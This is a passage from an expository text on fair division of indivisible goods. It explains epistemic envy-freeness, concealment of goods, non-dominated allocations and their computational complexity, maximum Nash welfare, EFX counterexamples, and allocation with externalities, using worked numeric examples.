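| proportional | 1/n of all the goods |
| max-min share | the worst bundle in the division that makes the worst bundle as large as possible |

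Each condition implies the next. If Ana can imagine a division in which her own bundle is the best, then her bundle is worth at least the smallest value that the best bundle can have across all divisions. The last two steps hold because the best bundle in any division is worth at least the average and the worst is worth at most the average. For two agents, the first four conditions are equivalent.

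The reviewers show that the first two conditions differ. To separate the second from the third, Aziz and colleagues use six goods:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 9 | 9 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20 | 13 | 13 |
| Cleo | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The min-max shares are 25 for Ana, 26 for Ben and 24 for Cleo. All three reach their shares if Ana gets goods 1, 2 and 3, worth 27, Ben gets 5 and 6, worth 26, and Cleo gets 4, worth 24. But Ana knows that the other two people hold goods 4, 5 and 6, so one of them must have at least two of these goods. Any two are worth at least 30 to her, so she would envy someone however the three goods were split.

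No other allocation is epistemically envy-free either. Ana and Ben each need at least one of the three large goods, for the reason just given. Each agent also needs at least a third of its total value for the goods, which is a little over 24 for Ana, a little over 23 for Ben and 24 for Cleo.

- If Ana and Ben hold all three large goods, Cleo needs all three small ones. One of Ana and Ben then has only a single good, which is not enough.
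- If Ana and Ben hold one large good each, whoever has good 4 also needs a small good, and anyone with good 5 or 6 needs two. There are only three small goods, so one of them must have good 4 and no small good is left. Cleo is left with good 5 or 6, which is worth only 12 to her.

A simpler example separates the third condition from the fourth. Ana and Ben each value a lamp at 4 and a camera at 6, and Cleo wants only a book. If Ana gets the lamp, Ben the camera and Cleo the book, Ana has 4 of a total value of 10, which is more than a third. But in any division someone gets the whole camera, so the best bundle is worth at least 6 to her. Whichever of Ana and Ben does not get the camera envies whoever has it, however they imagine the other goods are divided.

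The single bicycle shows that the last two conditions differ. However two agents divide it, one bundle is empty, so the max-min share is 0. The agent who gets nothing therefore receives the max-min share but less than half of the total value.

Proportionality and epistemic envy-freeness differ because goods are indivisible. The online notes *Epistemic fairness* include the result that the two are equivalent for a cake and additive valuations. If Ana is one of three agents and values her piece at a third of the cake or more, she can imagine the other two splitting the rest into pieces she values equally, each worth at most a third to her.

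An epistemically envy-free allocation does not have to be EF1. Suppose Ana has a desk she values at 10, Ben has four lamps she values at 5 each, and Cleo has a book that is the only thing Cleo wants and that Ana does not value. Ana can imagine that Ben and Cleo have two lamps each, in which case she envies neither of them. But Ben actually has all four lamps, which are worth 20 to Ana and still 15 after one is removed, so the allocation is not EF1.

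### Ignoring strangers or reasoning about them

Graph envy-freeness compares an agent's bundle only with those of its friends, so an agent without friends can receive nothing and still count as fairly treated. Epistemic envy-freeness implies proportionality in every network, so it rules this out. If an agent has nothing but values at least one good, somebody must hold that good, and the agent envies that person whether it can see them or not.

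Epistemic envy-freeness rules out many of the easy solutions for sparse networks. For example, giving everything to an agent nobody looks at no longer works in an acyclic network. If there are fewer goods than agents and everyone wants every good, no complete allocation is epistemically envy-free in any network. If all n agents have identical valuations, each needs at least 1/n of the total value, so all bundles must have equal value, whatever the network.

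Aziz and colleagues also define a condition between the two approaches. An agent must not envy any friend and must value its own bundle at no less than the average of its non-friends' bundles. Suppose Ana envies no friend, her bundle is worth 13 to her, and two strangers hold goods she values at 9, 7, 5 and 5. The strangers' average is 13, so she meets this condition. But the most even split of their goods is 14 and 12, so she would envy one of them however the goods were divided, and the allocation is not epistemically envy-free. If she valued the goods at 9, 7, 6 and 4, she could imagine each stranger holding a bundle worth 13.

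The average is easy to compute. Checking whether an allocation is epistemically envy-free can be hard, unlike checking graph envy-freeness, because it is a bin-packing problem. The unseen goods must fit into one bundle for each stranger, with no bundle worth more to the agent than the agent's own.

Neither approach accounts for how likely each division is. Aziz and colleagues describe a model in which each agent has a probability distribution over the other agents' valuations and uses it to estimate the average value of their bundles.

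### Unseen shares and EFX

The same idea gives a version of EFX that is much easier to achieve. An allocation is *epistemically EFX* if, for each agent, the goods it does not hold could be divided among the others so that the allocation satisfies EFX from that agent's point of view. Caragiannis, Garg and colleagues introduced this notion in *Existence and Computation of Epistemic EFX Allocations* (2022), proved that such an allocation always exists for additive valuations, and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. *Epistemic EFX Allocations Exist for Monotone Valuations* (2024) extends the existence result to all monotone valuations.

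It therefore also covers the example from the previous section with three agents, eight goods and no EFX allocation. When Ana holds A and y, Ben holds B, C, C and x, and Cleo holds A and B, only Ana's comparison with Ben violates EFX, because his bundle includes a B, a C and x. If Ana does not know who has what, she can imagine that one of the others holds A, B and B and the other holds C, C and x. Neither bundle contains a B, a C and x together, and neither is worth more than 2 to her, while her own is worth 6, so the allocation is epistemically EFX.

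Feldman, Fiat and colleagues (2026) report in *Epistemic Pairwise Maximin Share* that an allocation can always be epistemically EFX and EF1 at the same time. They also study a stricter condition, in which an agent pools her goods with those of any one other agent, divides them into two bundles as evenly as she can, and must already have at least the value of the worse bundle. When each agent may imagine how the others' goods are divided among them, they prove that an allocation satisfying this condition exists for three agents with additive valuations, and for any number of agents with at most two different additive valuations. For additive valuations in general, they can guarantee each agent 4/5 of the required value. For monotone valuations, such an allocation may not exist even for two agents, because with only one other agent there is no division to imagine.

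### Does concealment make an allocation fair?

One objection to hiding goods is that it removes the feeling of envy but leaves the unfairness in place. If Ben envies Ana's bicycle and she locks it in a shed, he may feel better, but he still has only what he had before. In the star example, Dan's goods are worth 7 out of a total of 49, well below a quarter, and he would envy Ana if he knew about the good she had hidden.

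One reply is that nobody has to hide anything, because k can measure how far an allocation is from being envy-free, just as EF1 measures envy by hypothetically removing a good. On this reading, uHEF-k is stricter than EF1, because it limits the total number of goods removed across all bundles and removes the same goods for everybody. This answers the objection about concealment, but it does not show that Dan's share is fair, and EF1 also allows that share.

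A second reply is that people regard such allocations as fair. The experiment in *Hide, Not Seek* tested this with 360 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant played a pirate whose captain had divided nine or ten goods among three or five pirates, and could either keep the bundle they had or swap it for another pirate's. Participants received a bonus if the total value of their goods passed a threshold. Each of them answered twelve questions about one of three types of allocation:

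- allocations with zero, one or two hidden goods that were envy-free apart from those goods
- allocations that satisfied a strong form of EF1, in which removing one particular good from each bundle ends everyone's envy
- ordinary EF1 allocations that would need many more removals

Where goods were missing from view, participants knew that other pirates might have hidden them or that they might have been lost at sea.

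Participants in the hidden-goods group swapped 28% as often as those in the strong EF1 group and 17% as often as those in the ordinary EF1 group. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that withholding information promotes perceived fairness, but some of the difference comes from the allocations themselves. About a third of the questions in the hidden-goods group used fully envy-free allocations with no hidden goods, while for the ordinary EF1 group they deliberately chose allocations that would need at least two more removals than there were agents to eliminate envy.

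The questions in which another pirate really had a better bundle are more informative. In these, participants in the hidden-goods group swapped only about 35% as often as those in the other two groups, and so gave up money by staying. Hiding goods therefore reduces visible dissatisfaction, as the objection already assumes, but this does not show that participants would have approved of the allocation if they had known everything. Staying may also have reflected caution, since a swap was a gamble, or a habit of keeping what one has. One participant wrote that "it seemed a no brainer to just never swap".

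Participants also took longer over questions with hidden goods and rated them as harder. The more goods were hidden, the longer they took and the more often they swapped. When their own bundle was already the best, they swapped about 4.5 times as often as the strong EF1 group. Much the same happened in questions where no goods were hidden, so the cause may have been the framing, which led them to expect hidden goods.

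Other experiments suggest that envy may not be people's main concern. Hosseini and colleagues cite work by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe in which people bargaining over goods cared first about equal outcomes and considered envy only when equality and efficiency did not settle the choice. Hiding goods does not make outcomes more equal.

A third reply is that agents often lack information anyway, and there can be good reasons not to supply it. Aziz and colleagues mention privacy as one such reason. Heirs, for example, may not want their relatives to know what they received. Privacy justifies letting owners keep their goods to themselves, but not letting an organiser choose which goods to hide so that nobody complains. The University of California pay study also shows that satisfaction based on ignorance is fragile.

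Agents may also work out what has been hidden. If all four agents in the star example saw one another and Ana, Ben and Cleo hid their first picks, Dan would see bundles worth 6, 5 and 4. But if he knew the goods were worth 49 in total, he would know that the other three had 42 between them, so at least one had 14 or more.

Epistemic envy-freeness withstands the objection better because it already allows for this kind of reasoning and guarantees each agent a proportional share, at least 1/n of the total, whatever the agent later learns. Feldman and colleagues note that agents can check epistemic fairness from their own bundles, without knowing how the other goods are divided. Hiding goods doesn't guarantee a proportional share, since an agent with an empty bundle can pass the test if the goods it would envy are hidden.

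Even so, the absence of envy depends on what agents know about one another, including the others' tastes, which the definition does not require an agent to consider. Suppose Ana has paper 1 and knows that Ben shares her tastes and that the allocation is epistemically envy-free. Ben must then have at least a third of the total value of 23, and without paper 1 he can reach that only with both paper 2 and paper 3. Ana can conclude that he has papers worth 12 to her, so she envies him, although nobody has told her what he received. Her own paper is worth 10 to her, which is still more than a third of the total.

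## Fair but wasteful: non-dominated allocations

An organiser can prevent envy by hiding a good or by giving it to someone whom nobody looks at. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends and both want the only camera, while Cleo has no friends and no use for it. Giving the camera to Cleo produces a complete allocation, which is graph envy-free because Ana and Ben each see the other with nothing. But this allocation is dominated, because giving the camera to Ana instead would make her better off and nobody worse off.

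The non-dominated allocations give the camera to Ana or to Ben, and whoever doesn't get it envies the other. So no allocation is both fair and non-dominated, although some are fair and others are non-dominated.

In a sparse network, goods can disappear into the hands of anyone out of sight, so completeness is a weak demand.

Strangers may also hold each other's favourites. If Ana has a book and wants a camera, and Cleo has the camera and wants the book, both would gain from a swap. Ordinary envy-freeness rules out the original allocation because each would envy the other, but graph envy-freeness allows it if they are strangers. The swap can create envy, for instance if Ana's friend Ben wants the camera too.

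An allocation is dominated only if its waste can be removed without making anyone worse off. If Cleo valued the camera at 1, and Ana and Ben valued it at 1,000, giving it to Cleo would be fair and non-dominated, because taking it away would make her worse off.

Bredereck and colleagues observe that every complete allocation is non-dominated when agents have identical additive valuations. This is because when a good moves from one agent to another, the first loses exactly what the second gains. With binary valuations, an allocation is non-dominated if and only if every good that somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it.

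### Taking goods in the order of the links

In an acyclic network, a fair and non-dominated allocation always exists if valuations are additive. The following method finds one:

1. List the agents so that everyone comes before the people they look at. To do this, put an agent nobody looks at first, remove that agent from the network, and repeat.
2. Go down the list and let each agent take every remaining good that it values above 0.
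3. Give any goods that are left, which nobody values, to anyone.

Suppose Ana compares her items with Ben's, and Ben compares his with Cleo's. Ana and Cleo want a book, Ben and Cleo want a camera, and only Cleo wants a lamp. Ana takes the book, Ben the camera and Cleo the lamp.

The allocation is fair because anyone Ana looks at comes after her on the list. That person gets only goods Ana left behind, so each is worth 0 to her, and since valuations are additive, so is the whole bundle.

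It is also non-dominated. Suppose another allocation is at least as good for everyone. The first agent already has everything it values, so it must keep all those goods. The second agent has everything it values among the rest, so it must keep those as well. The same holds for each agent down the list, so nobody can gain.

Additivity matters because Ana may value a left boot and a right boot at 0 each but still value the pair. She would leave both and might then envy Ben if he got them. A different rule works for all valuations. It keeps the allocations that are best for the first agent on the list, then among these the ones that are best for the second, and so on. No allocation can dominate the result, because the rule would have eliminated the result at the first agent who preferred the other allocation. Anyone Ana looks at comes later on the list. If she envied one of them, swapping their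 bundles would make her better off without affecting anyone before her, so the rule would have chosen the swapped allocation instead. A fair and non-dominated allocation therefore exists in every acyclic network, but the rule may be slow to carry out.

Bredereck and colleagues use another procedure for the additive case. It hands out goods one at a time to the agent who values the good most among those nobody looks at, and removes agents who value none of the remaining goods. As printed, it can end in a dominated allocation. Suppose the only link is from Ana to Cleo, and the goods come in this order:

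| | Book | Pen | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Cleo | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Ben gets the book because Cleo has to wait while Ana is still in the network. Ana gets the pen and leaves, and then Cleo gets the radio. If Ben and Cleo swapped goods, his value would rise from 1 to 9 and hers from 10 to 100. The theorem is still correct, since taking goods in the order of the links avoids this inefficiency.

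An allocation that is both fair and non-dominated can still be very unequal. If everyone values everything, the first agent on the list gets every item. Less extreme allocations may also exist. When four agents in a row shared six identical mugs, all nine fair divisions were non-dominated, including the one that gave them 2, 2, 1 and 1 mugs.

The highest total value is harder to achieve than a non-dominated allocation. If Ana looks at Ben, and the only good is worth 1 to her and 2 to him, the total is highest when Ben has it, but then Ana envies him. Bredereck and colleagues prove that finding a fair allocation with the highest total is NP-hard in acyclic networks, even if all values are 0, 1 or 2.

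The method can fail when the rest of the network contains cycles. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends who both want a red camera and a blue one, and Cleo, who has no friends in the network, wants only the red one. If Cleo takes the red camera first, Ana and Ben are left with one camera between them. The fair and non-dominated solution gives Ana and Ben one camera each and Cleo nothing.

### Ruling out every improvement

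Even checking that an allocation is non-dominated can be hard. Suppose Ana holds goods worth 9, 7, 6 and 4 to both her and Ben, and Ben holds a bicycle worth 13.5 to her and 12.5 to him. Any improvement must move the bicycle to Ana in return for goods worth at least 12.5 and at most 13.5. The goods worth 9 and 4 total 13, so swapping them for the bicycle makes both better off by 0.5. If Ana's goods were worth 9, 7, 5 and 5 instead, no combination would total 13 and the allocation would be non-dominated. The check is therefore at least as hard as the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a set of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

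A computer can quickly confirm that an allocation is dominated if given a better one. Confirming that an allocation is non-dominated requires ruling out every alternative. Problems whose "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly form the class *coNP*, the counterpart of NP. *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems* (de Keijzer, 2008) proves that checking whether an allocation is non-dominated is coNP-complete for additive valuations, meaning that the problem is in coNP and at least as hard as every other problem in it. The proof turns a logical puzzle into an allocation that is dominated exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

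Finding an allocation with both properties combines the two difficulties, because we must decide whether *there is* a fair allocation A such that, *for every* allocation B, B does not dominate A. Questions with one "there is" followed by one "for every" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, while NP questions have only the "there is" part. De Keijzer proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for additive valuations when everyone sees everyone. It is at least as hard on arbitrary networks, since these include the complete network.

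This matters in practice because a computer can quickly translate an NP problem into a single logical formula or integer program for a standard solver. No such quick translation exists for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem unless NP and coNP are the same class, which most researchers doubt. An organiser might have to find a fair allocation, search for an improvement, and start again whenever they find one.

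Bu and Tao worked out when the problem reaches this level for additive valuations and a complete network:

| Number of agents | Values 0 or 1 | Whole numbers up to a fixed limit of at least 2 | Any whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| a fixed larger number | easy | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| unlimited | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The case of two agents is an exception. Each agent is free of envy exactly when its bundle is worth at least half the total to it, so an improvement, which lowers nobody's value, preserves envy-freeness. If an envy-free allocation exists, improving it until no improvement is possible therefore gives one that is also non-dominated. The organiser only has to establish that an envy-free allocation exists, which is an NP problem.

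With three agents, an improvement can create envy. In the opening example, Ana gained by exchanging the radio for the bicycle, and Ben began to envy her.

### Non-wasteful allocations with binary valuations

With binary valuations, the problem is in NP because a computer can check for waste one good at a time. However, *On Fair Division with Binary Valuations Respecting Social Networks* proves that finding a fair and non-wasteful allocation is NP-hard even if the agents form a path or have only two different valuations. In an acyclic network with one-way links, having the agents take goods in order solves the problem.

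The same paper also replaces envy-freeness with two forms of proportionality. In the *local* form, each agent must value its own bundle at least as much as the average of its friends' bundles, and finding a non-wasteful allocation is NP-hard. In the *quasi-global* form, an agent with d friends must receive at least 1/(d + 1) of its value for all the goods, and finding a non-wasteful allocation is easy.

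The quasi-global form is easier because each agent's claim is a fixed number. An agent who wants seven goods and has two friends needs at least three of those goods, whatever the friends receive. The organiser only has to match goods to agents who want them until all claims are met, and can then give each remaining good to anyone who wants it.

The drawback is that agents with fewer friends have larger claims. If ten agents in a row all want the same 30 goods, the two at the ends can each claim 15 and the other eight can each claim 10. Their claims total 110 goods. An agent with no friends can claim everything it wants.

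### Maximising the product of the values

If the organiser accepts EF1 instead of exact envy-freeness, fairness no longer conflicts with efficiency for additive valuations. The *maximum Nash welfare* rule chooses an allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values for their own bundles. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues prove in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that such an allocation is both EF1 and non-dominated.

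In the opening example, the bicycle, lamp, radio and desk are worth 10, 6, 6 and 8 to Ana, 10, 5, 5 and 10 to Ben, and 10, 0, 10 and 10 to Cleo. Some of the possible allocations are:

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| bicycle | lamp, radio | desk | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 |
| lamp, radio | desk | bicycle | 12 × 10 × 10 = 1,200 |
| bicycle | lamp, desk | radio | 10 × 15 × 10 = 1,500 |
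| bicycle, lamp | desk | radio | 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 |

No other allocation has a product above 1,500, so the rule selects the last row, the same EF1 allocation that round-robin picking produced. Ben envies Ana, but if the friendship network were a path with Cleo in the middle, he would not compare himself with Ana, and the allocation would be graph envy-free.

The allocation in the second row is envy-free even when everyone sees everyone, but the rule does not select it. Maximising the product guarantees EF1 but does not always produce an envy-free allocation when one exists.

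The selected allocation is non-dominated because, if all values are positive, an allocation that is better for one agent and no worse for the others has a larger product.

For EF1, suppose Ana values her own bundle at A and Ben values his at B. Take any good g in Ben's bundle, worth a_g to her and b_g to him. Because the product is already as large as possible, moving g to Ana cannot increase it:

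(A + a_g)(B − b_g) ≤ A · B, and therefore a_g · B ≤ b_g · (A + a_g).

Let a* be Ana's value for her favourite good in Ben's bundle. Since a_g is at most a*, it follows that a_g · B ≤ b_g · (A + a*) for every g. Adding up these inequalities over all of Ben's goods gives

(Ana's value for Ben's bundle) · B ≤ B · (A + a*).

Dividing by B shows that Ana values Ben's bundle at no more than A + a*, so she would not envy him if we removed her favourite good in that bundle.

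Sometimes the product of the agents' values is 0 in every allocation, as with the single camera. *Fairness under Equal-Sized Bundles* (2025), which studies allocations that give everyone the same number of goods, handles such cases by first maximising the number of agents with a positive value and then the product of their values. This rule gives the camera to Ana or Ben, but never to Cleo. The other friend is envious, but only because of one good.

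The rule does not depend on the scale of anyone's values. Doubling all of Ana's values doubles every product, so the same allocation wins. A rule that maximised the sum would favour whoever used larger numbers.

The guarantee holds in every friendship network, because removing links only removes comparisons and the network has no effect on whether an allocation is non-dominated. But the rule can miss envy-free allocations that a particular network allows. Suppose Ana looks at Ben, who looks at nobody. A bicycle is worth 10 to Ana and 12 to Ben, and a mug is worth 1 to each. The product is 12 if Ben gets the bicycle and 10 if Ana does, so the rule gives Ben the bicycle and Ana envies him. Giving Ana the bicycle and Ben the mug would be graph envy-free and non-dominated.

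Finding the largest product is NP-hard. According to Hsu, it is easy with binary valuations but already hard with three possible values. A fast method guarantees about 0.346 of the highest Nash welfare, measured as the geometric mean of the agents' values, and no fast method can guarantee more than about 0.999 unless P = NP. An organiser who only wants an EF1 and non-dominated allocation does not need the largest product, and can find such an allocation quickly if the values are not very large numbers or the number of agents is fixed.

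The guarantee does not extend to submodular valuations, where a good adds less value to a larger bundle. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that EF1 and non-domination can conflict for these valuations, and Mahabadi and colleagues note that this can happen with only two agents.

### Four agents and eight goods

EFX and non-domination can conflict even with additive valuations. The two-agent example with the bicycle, the lamp and the radio already showed this for the stricter version of EFX, but there each agent had no use for one of the goods. In October 2026, Mahabadi and colleagues published an example in which every good has a positive value to everyone:

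| | x | y | a | b | c | d | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Cleo | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In every EFX allocation, the large goods x and y must each be somebody's only good. Suppose instead that two agents each hold one large good together with something else. The other two agents would each need goods worth at least 7 to them, or they would envy one of these holders even after a good was removed from the holder's bundle. But at most four smaller goods, worth no more than 3 each, would be left for the two of them, giving a total of at most 12 when they need 14. The other cases fail for similar reasons.

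Two agents therefore each hold only one large good, and the other two divide the remaining six goods. This leaves room for trades. Ana would gain by exchanging x, worth 7 to her, for a, b and p, worth 8. Cleo would lose nothing by exchanging c and d, worth 6 to her, for y.

Apart from cases that are the same after renaming agents and goods, it is enough to consider three combinations of values. Every EFX allocation gives the agents one of these combinations or something no better for anyone. The combinations, with values listed for Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, are each dominated:

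| Values under EFX | Allocation that dominates it | Its values |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 8, 6 | Ana x; Ben b, c, q; Cleo y, p; Dan a, d | 7, 8, 8, 6 |
| 7, 7, 9, 5 | Ana a, b, p; Ben y; Cleo x, c; Dan d, q | 8, 7, 10, 5 |
| 7, 9, 6, 6 | Ana a, b, p; Ben y, q; Cleo c, d; Dan x | 8, 9, 6, 6 |

There are only 65,536 ways to allocate the goods, so a computer can easily confirm the result.

The conflict persists even if EFX only has to hold approximately. For every α above 2/3, Mahabadi and colleagues construct an example with four agents and nine goods in which no non-dominated allocation is α-EFX. It is an open question whether some smaller fraction can always be guaranteed when values are positive.

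If all values are positive, a non-dominated EFX allocation always exists for two agents with additive valuations, for agents with identical valuations, and when there are only two types of goods or only two possible values. In the last case, maximising the product of the agents' values produces one.

A missing link can also resolve it. In the first dominating allocation in the table, only Dan's envy of Cleo violates EFX. He values his own goods at 6, and Cleo holds p as well as y, which alone is worth 7 to him. If Dan and Cleo are not friends, the allocation is EFX along every link.

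It is also non-dominated. Its values add up to 29, and no allocation can total more than 30, so an improvement would have to reach 30 by giving every good to someone who values it most. Ana or Cleo would then hold x, and Ben or Dan would hold y. The two agents left without a large good would have to rely on their favourite medium and small goods, and in all four cases both would need the same medium good to keep their present value.

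### Domination applied to envy

An organiser can also compare allocations by how much envy they cause. *Minimizing and balancing envy among agents using Ordered Weighted Average* (Shams, Beynier and colleagues, 2021) defines an agent's envy as the largest amount by which it values another bundle above its own, or 0 if it values no other bundle more. One allocation's list of envies dominates another's if no agent's envy is higher and at least one agent's is lower.

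In one of their examples, four goods have these values:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

No envy-free allocation exists. Three of the possible allocations are:

| | Ana gets | Ben gets | Cleo gets | Envy of Ana, Ben, Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 3, 4 | 4, 0, 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 1, 4 | 0, 3, 2 |
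| Third | 2 | 1 | 3, 4 | 0, 3, 1 |

The third list dominates the second, because Cleo's envy is lower and nobody else's changes. Neither the first nor the third dominates the other, since Ana has less envy in the third and Ben has less in the first.

To compare more allocations, Shams and colleagues also use *Lorenz domination*, which ignores who is envious. It compares the largest envy in each list, then the sum of the two largest, and so on. These values are 3, 4 and 4 for the third allocation and 4, 5 and 5 for the first, so the third is better. The second allocation, with 3, 5 and 5, also beats the first. Both have a total envy of 5, but the second spreads it more evenly.

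Reducing envy in this way does not guarantee EF1. Shams and colleagues give an example with four agents and five goods:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 14 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best allocation by their measure gives good 1 to Ana, goods 2, 3 and 4 to Ben, good 5 to Dan and nothing to Cleo. Ben and Cleo each have an envy of 14. Cleo would still envy Ben whichever one of his goods were removed, so the allocation is not EF1. But giving her one of Ben's goods would lower her envy only to 13 and raise his to 16.

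Such failures are rare in practice. Shams and colleagues tested 3,535 real problems from Spliddit, using three ways of weighting the agents' envies and assuming that every agent sees every other. More than 99% of the least-envy allocations were EF1. An envy-free allocation existed in 65.4% of the problems. Minimising envy always finds one if it exists, whereas maximising the product found one in only 57.2% of the problems. But only 77% to 79% of the least-envy allocations were non-dominated, while all of the product-maximising ones were.

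The definition can be applied to a friendship network by counting only envy between friends. Using envy as the only criterion can waste goods, however. In the camera example, giving the camera to Cleo leaves everyone with an envy of 0, which no other allocation can improve on, although nobody benefits from the camera.

A similar conflict arises in house allocation when there are spare houses. If Ana and Ben both like only the first of three houses, leaving it empty prevents envy, but either of them could move in without making the other worse off. Hosseini and colleagues prove that in some cases every non-dominated allocation leaves more agents envious than necessary.

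One way to combine the two criteria is to require efficiency first and then minimise envy. Kwon and Shorrer (2023) do this in *Justified-Envy-Minimal Efficient Mechanisms for Priority-Based Matching*, which concerns places or organs that people have different priorities for. Envy counts as justified only if the envious person has the higher priority. Kwon and Shorrer compare procedures rather than single allocations, and show that among efficient procedures, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance is minimal in justified envy, while the better-known top trading cycles is not. Top trading cycles is minimal among efficient procedures in which nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

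## When friends share, trade or benefit from each other's goods

Friends can use each other's things as well as compare what they own, but so far we have assumed that a good is useful only to its owner. If Ana has a camera, her friend Ben may enjoy the photos she takes, borrow the camera or buy it from her. All three can reduce envy when no allocation would be fair without them.

### Benefiting from a friend's goods

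Economists call the effect of one person's goods on another person an *externality*. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items With Externalities* (Ghodsi, Saleh and Seddighin, 2018) models these effects as a network of weighted one-way links. If the link from Ana to Ben has weight 0.2, Ben gets 0.2 times the value he places on Ana's goods. His weight for his own goods is 0.8 if nobody else affects him.

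With externalities, comparing bundles is no longer a good test of envy. Suppose Ben values Ana's camera at 10 and his own lamp at 6, and gets half the value of anything she holds. His total is 6 + 5 = 11, which is more than the camera alone is worth to him, but swapping bundles with Ana would raise it to 10 + 3 = 13. Under the usual definition, which Velez proposed in 2016, one agent therefore envies another if the first would gain from the two swapping bundles while everyone else keeps theirs. Without externalities, this is ordinary envy.

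Now suppose the camera is the only good, Ana has it, and both friends value it at 10. The result depends on the fraction of the value that reaches Ben:

| Fraction | Ben's value now | Ben's value after a swap | Gain from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| one half | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| one | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The envy disappears only when Ben benefits as much from Ana's camera as he would from his own. In general, if he gets a fraction f of the value of all her goods, he gains (1 − f) times the difference between the value he places on her bundle and the value he places on his own by swapping. For any f below 1, he envies her in the same cases as he would without the benefit, but less strongly.

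If people get the full value of their friends' goods and no value from strangers' goods, they can envy only strangers. Ben then does not envy his friend Ana for her camera, but Cleo does if she wants one and is a stranger to Ana. If people instead compare themselves only with friends, Ben can envy Ana but Cleo cannot.

Some goods are easier to share than others. Suppose Ben gets 80% of a camera's value when a friend has it, but nothing from a friend's concert ticket. He values the camera at 10 and the ticket at 6. If he has the ticket and his friend Ana has the camera, his total is 6 + 8 = 14, and swapping would reduce it to 10. When we check whether Ben envies Ana, the camera therefore counts as only 2, the value he loses because she has it instead of him.

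Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity of Fair Division of Indivisible Items with Externalities*, prove that the problem reduces to one without externalities if the fraction depends only on the friend or only on the good. Earlier results then apply. For example, if agents take turns picking goods by their reduced values, removing one good is enough to end any envy (EF1).

### When a good is worth more in a friend's hands

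The reduction fails when the fraction depends on both the friend and the good, for instance if Ana lends her records but not her camera and Cleo does the opposite. In the general model, V_i(j, g) is the value that agent i gets when agent j holds good g, and it may be negative. An agent's total value is the sum of these values over all goods, including those that other agents hold.

Connor, Narayan and colleagues (2026) simplify this in *Tight Asymptotic Bounds for Fair Division With Externalities* by using differences in value. Let v_ij(g) = V_i(i, g) − V_i(j, g), which is how much better off agent i is when it holds g than when j does. Agent i then envies j exactly when v_ij(A_j) > v_ij(A_i). This is the ordinary definition except that i has a separate valuation for each agent it compares itself with.

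Graph envy-freeness is a special case, in which v_ij is i's ordinary valuation if i is linked to j and 0 otherwise.

The differences can be negative even when everybody likes the good. Suppose Ana has a camera and a piano, and Ben has nothing. The camera is worth 10 to Ben if he has it and nothing if Ana does. He has no room for a piano, so it is worth 2 to him in his own flat, but 5 in Ana's, where he can play it.

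| | Ben's value now | Ben's value after a swap | Envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| camera and piano | 0 + 5 = 5 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 7 |
| piano removed | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| camera removed | 5 | 2 | none |

Removing the piano increases Ben's envy, so EF1 and EFX, which require envy to end after removing some good and any good respectively, need new definitions. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (Aziz, Suksompong and colleagues, 2021) defines EF1 to mean that for every pair of agents, removing at most one item, from either bundle, ends any wish to swap. For EFX, every single-item removal that reduces the envy must also end it. Ana's bundle passes both tests because removing the camera ends Ben's envy and removing any other item doesn't reduce it.

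### Three firms and a licence

Even with externalities, cut-and-choose gives two agents an EFX allocation, and a computer can find one quickly. The agent who divides the items starts with those whose ownership matters most.

For three agents, however, an EFX allocation may not exist. Aziz and colleagues prove this with seven items, which we can think of as six identical machines and a licence that three firms have to share. A machine is worth 21 to the firm that holds it and 16 to each of the others, so the difference is always 5. Ben's and Cleo's firms are rivals, and each gets nothing if the other has the licence:

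| | Ana holds the licence | Ben holds it | Cleo holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ana | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Value to Ben | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Value to Cleo | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The licence counts as 24 − 16 = 8 when Ben compares himself with Ana, and as 24 when he compares himself with Cleo. For Cleo, it likewise counts as 8 in the comparison with Ana and 24 in the comparison with Ben. For Ana, it counts as only 1.

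Suppose Ana has the licence and k machines. If k is 0, she tolerates at most one machine in each of the other bundles, which leaves at least four machines unassigned. If k is at least 1, Ben still values Ana's bundle at 5(k − 1) + 8 = 5k + 3 after one machine is removed, so he needs at least k + 1 machines, and so does Cleo. Ana values her own bundle at 5k + 1, so she tolerates at most k + 1 machines in either of theirs. Ben and Cleo must therefore have exactly k + 1 machines each, which makes the total 3k + 2, and this is never six for a whole number k.

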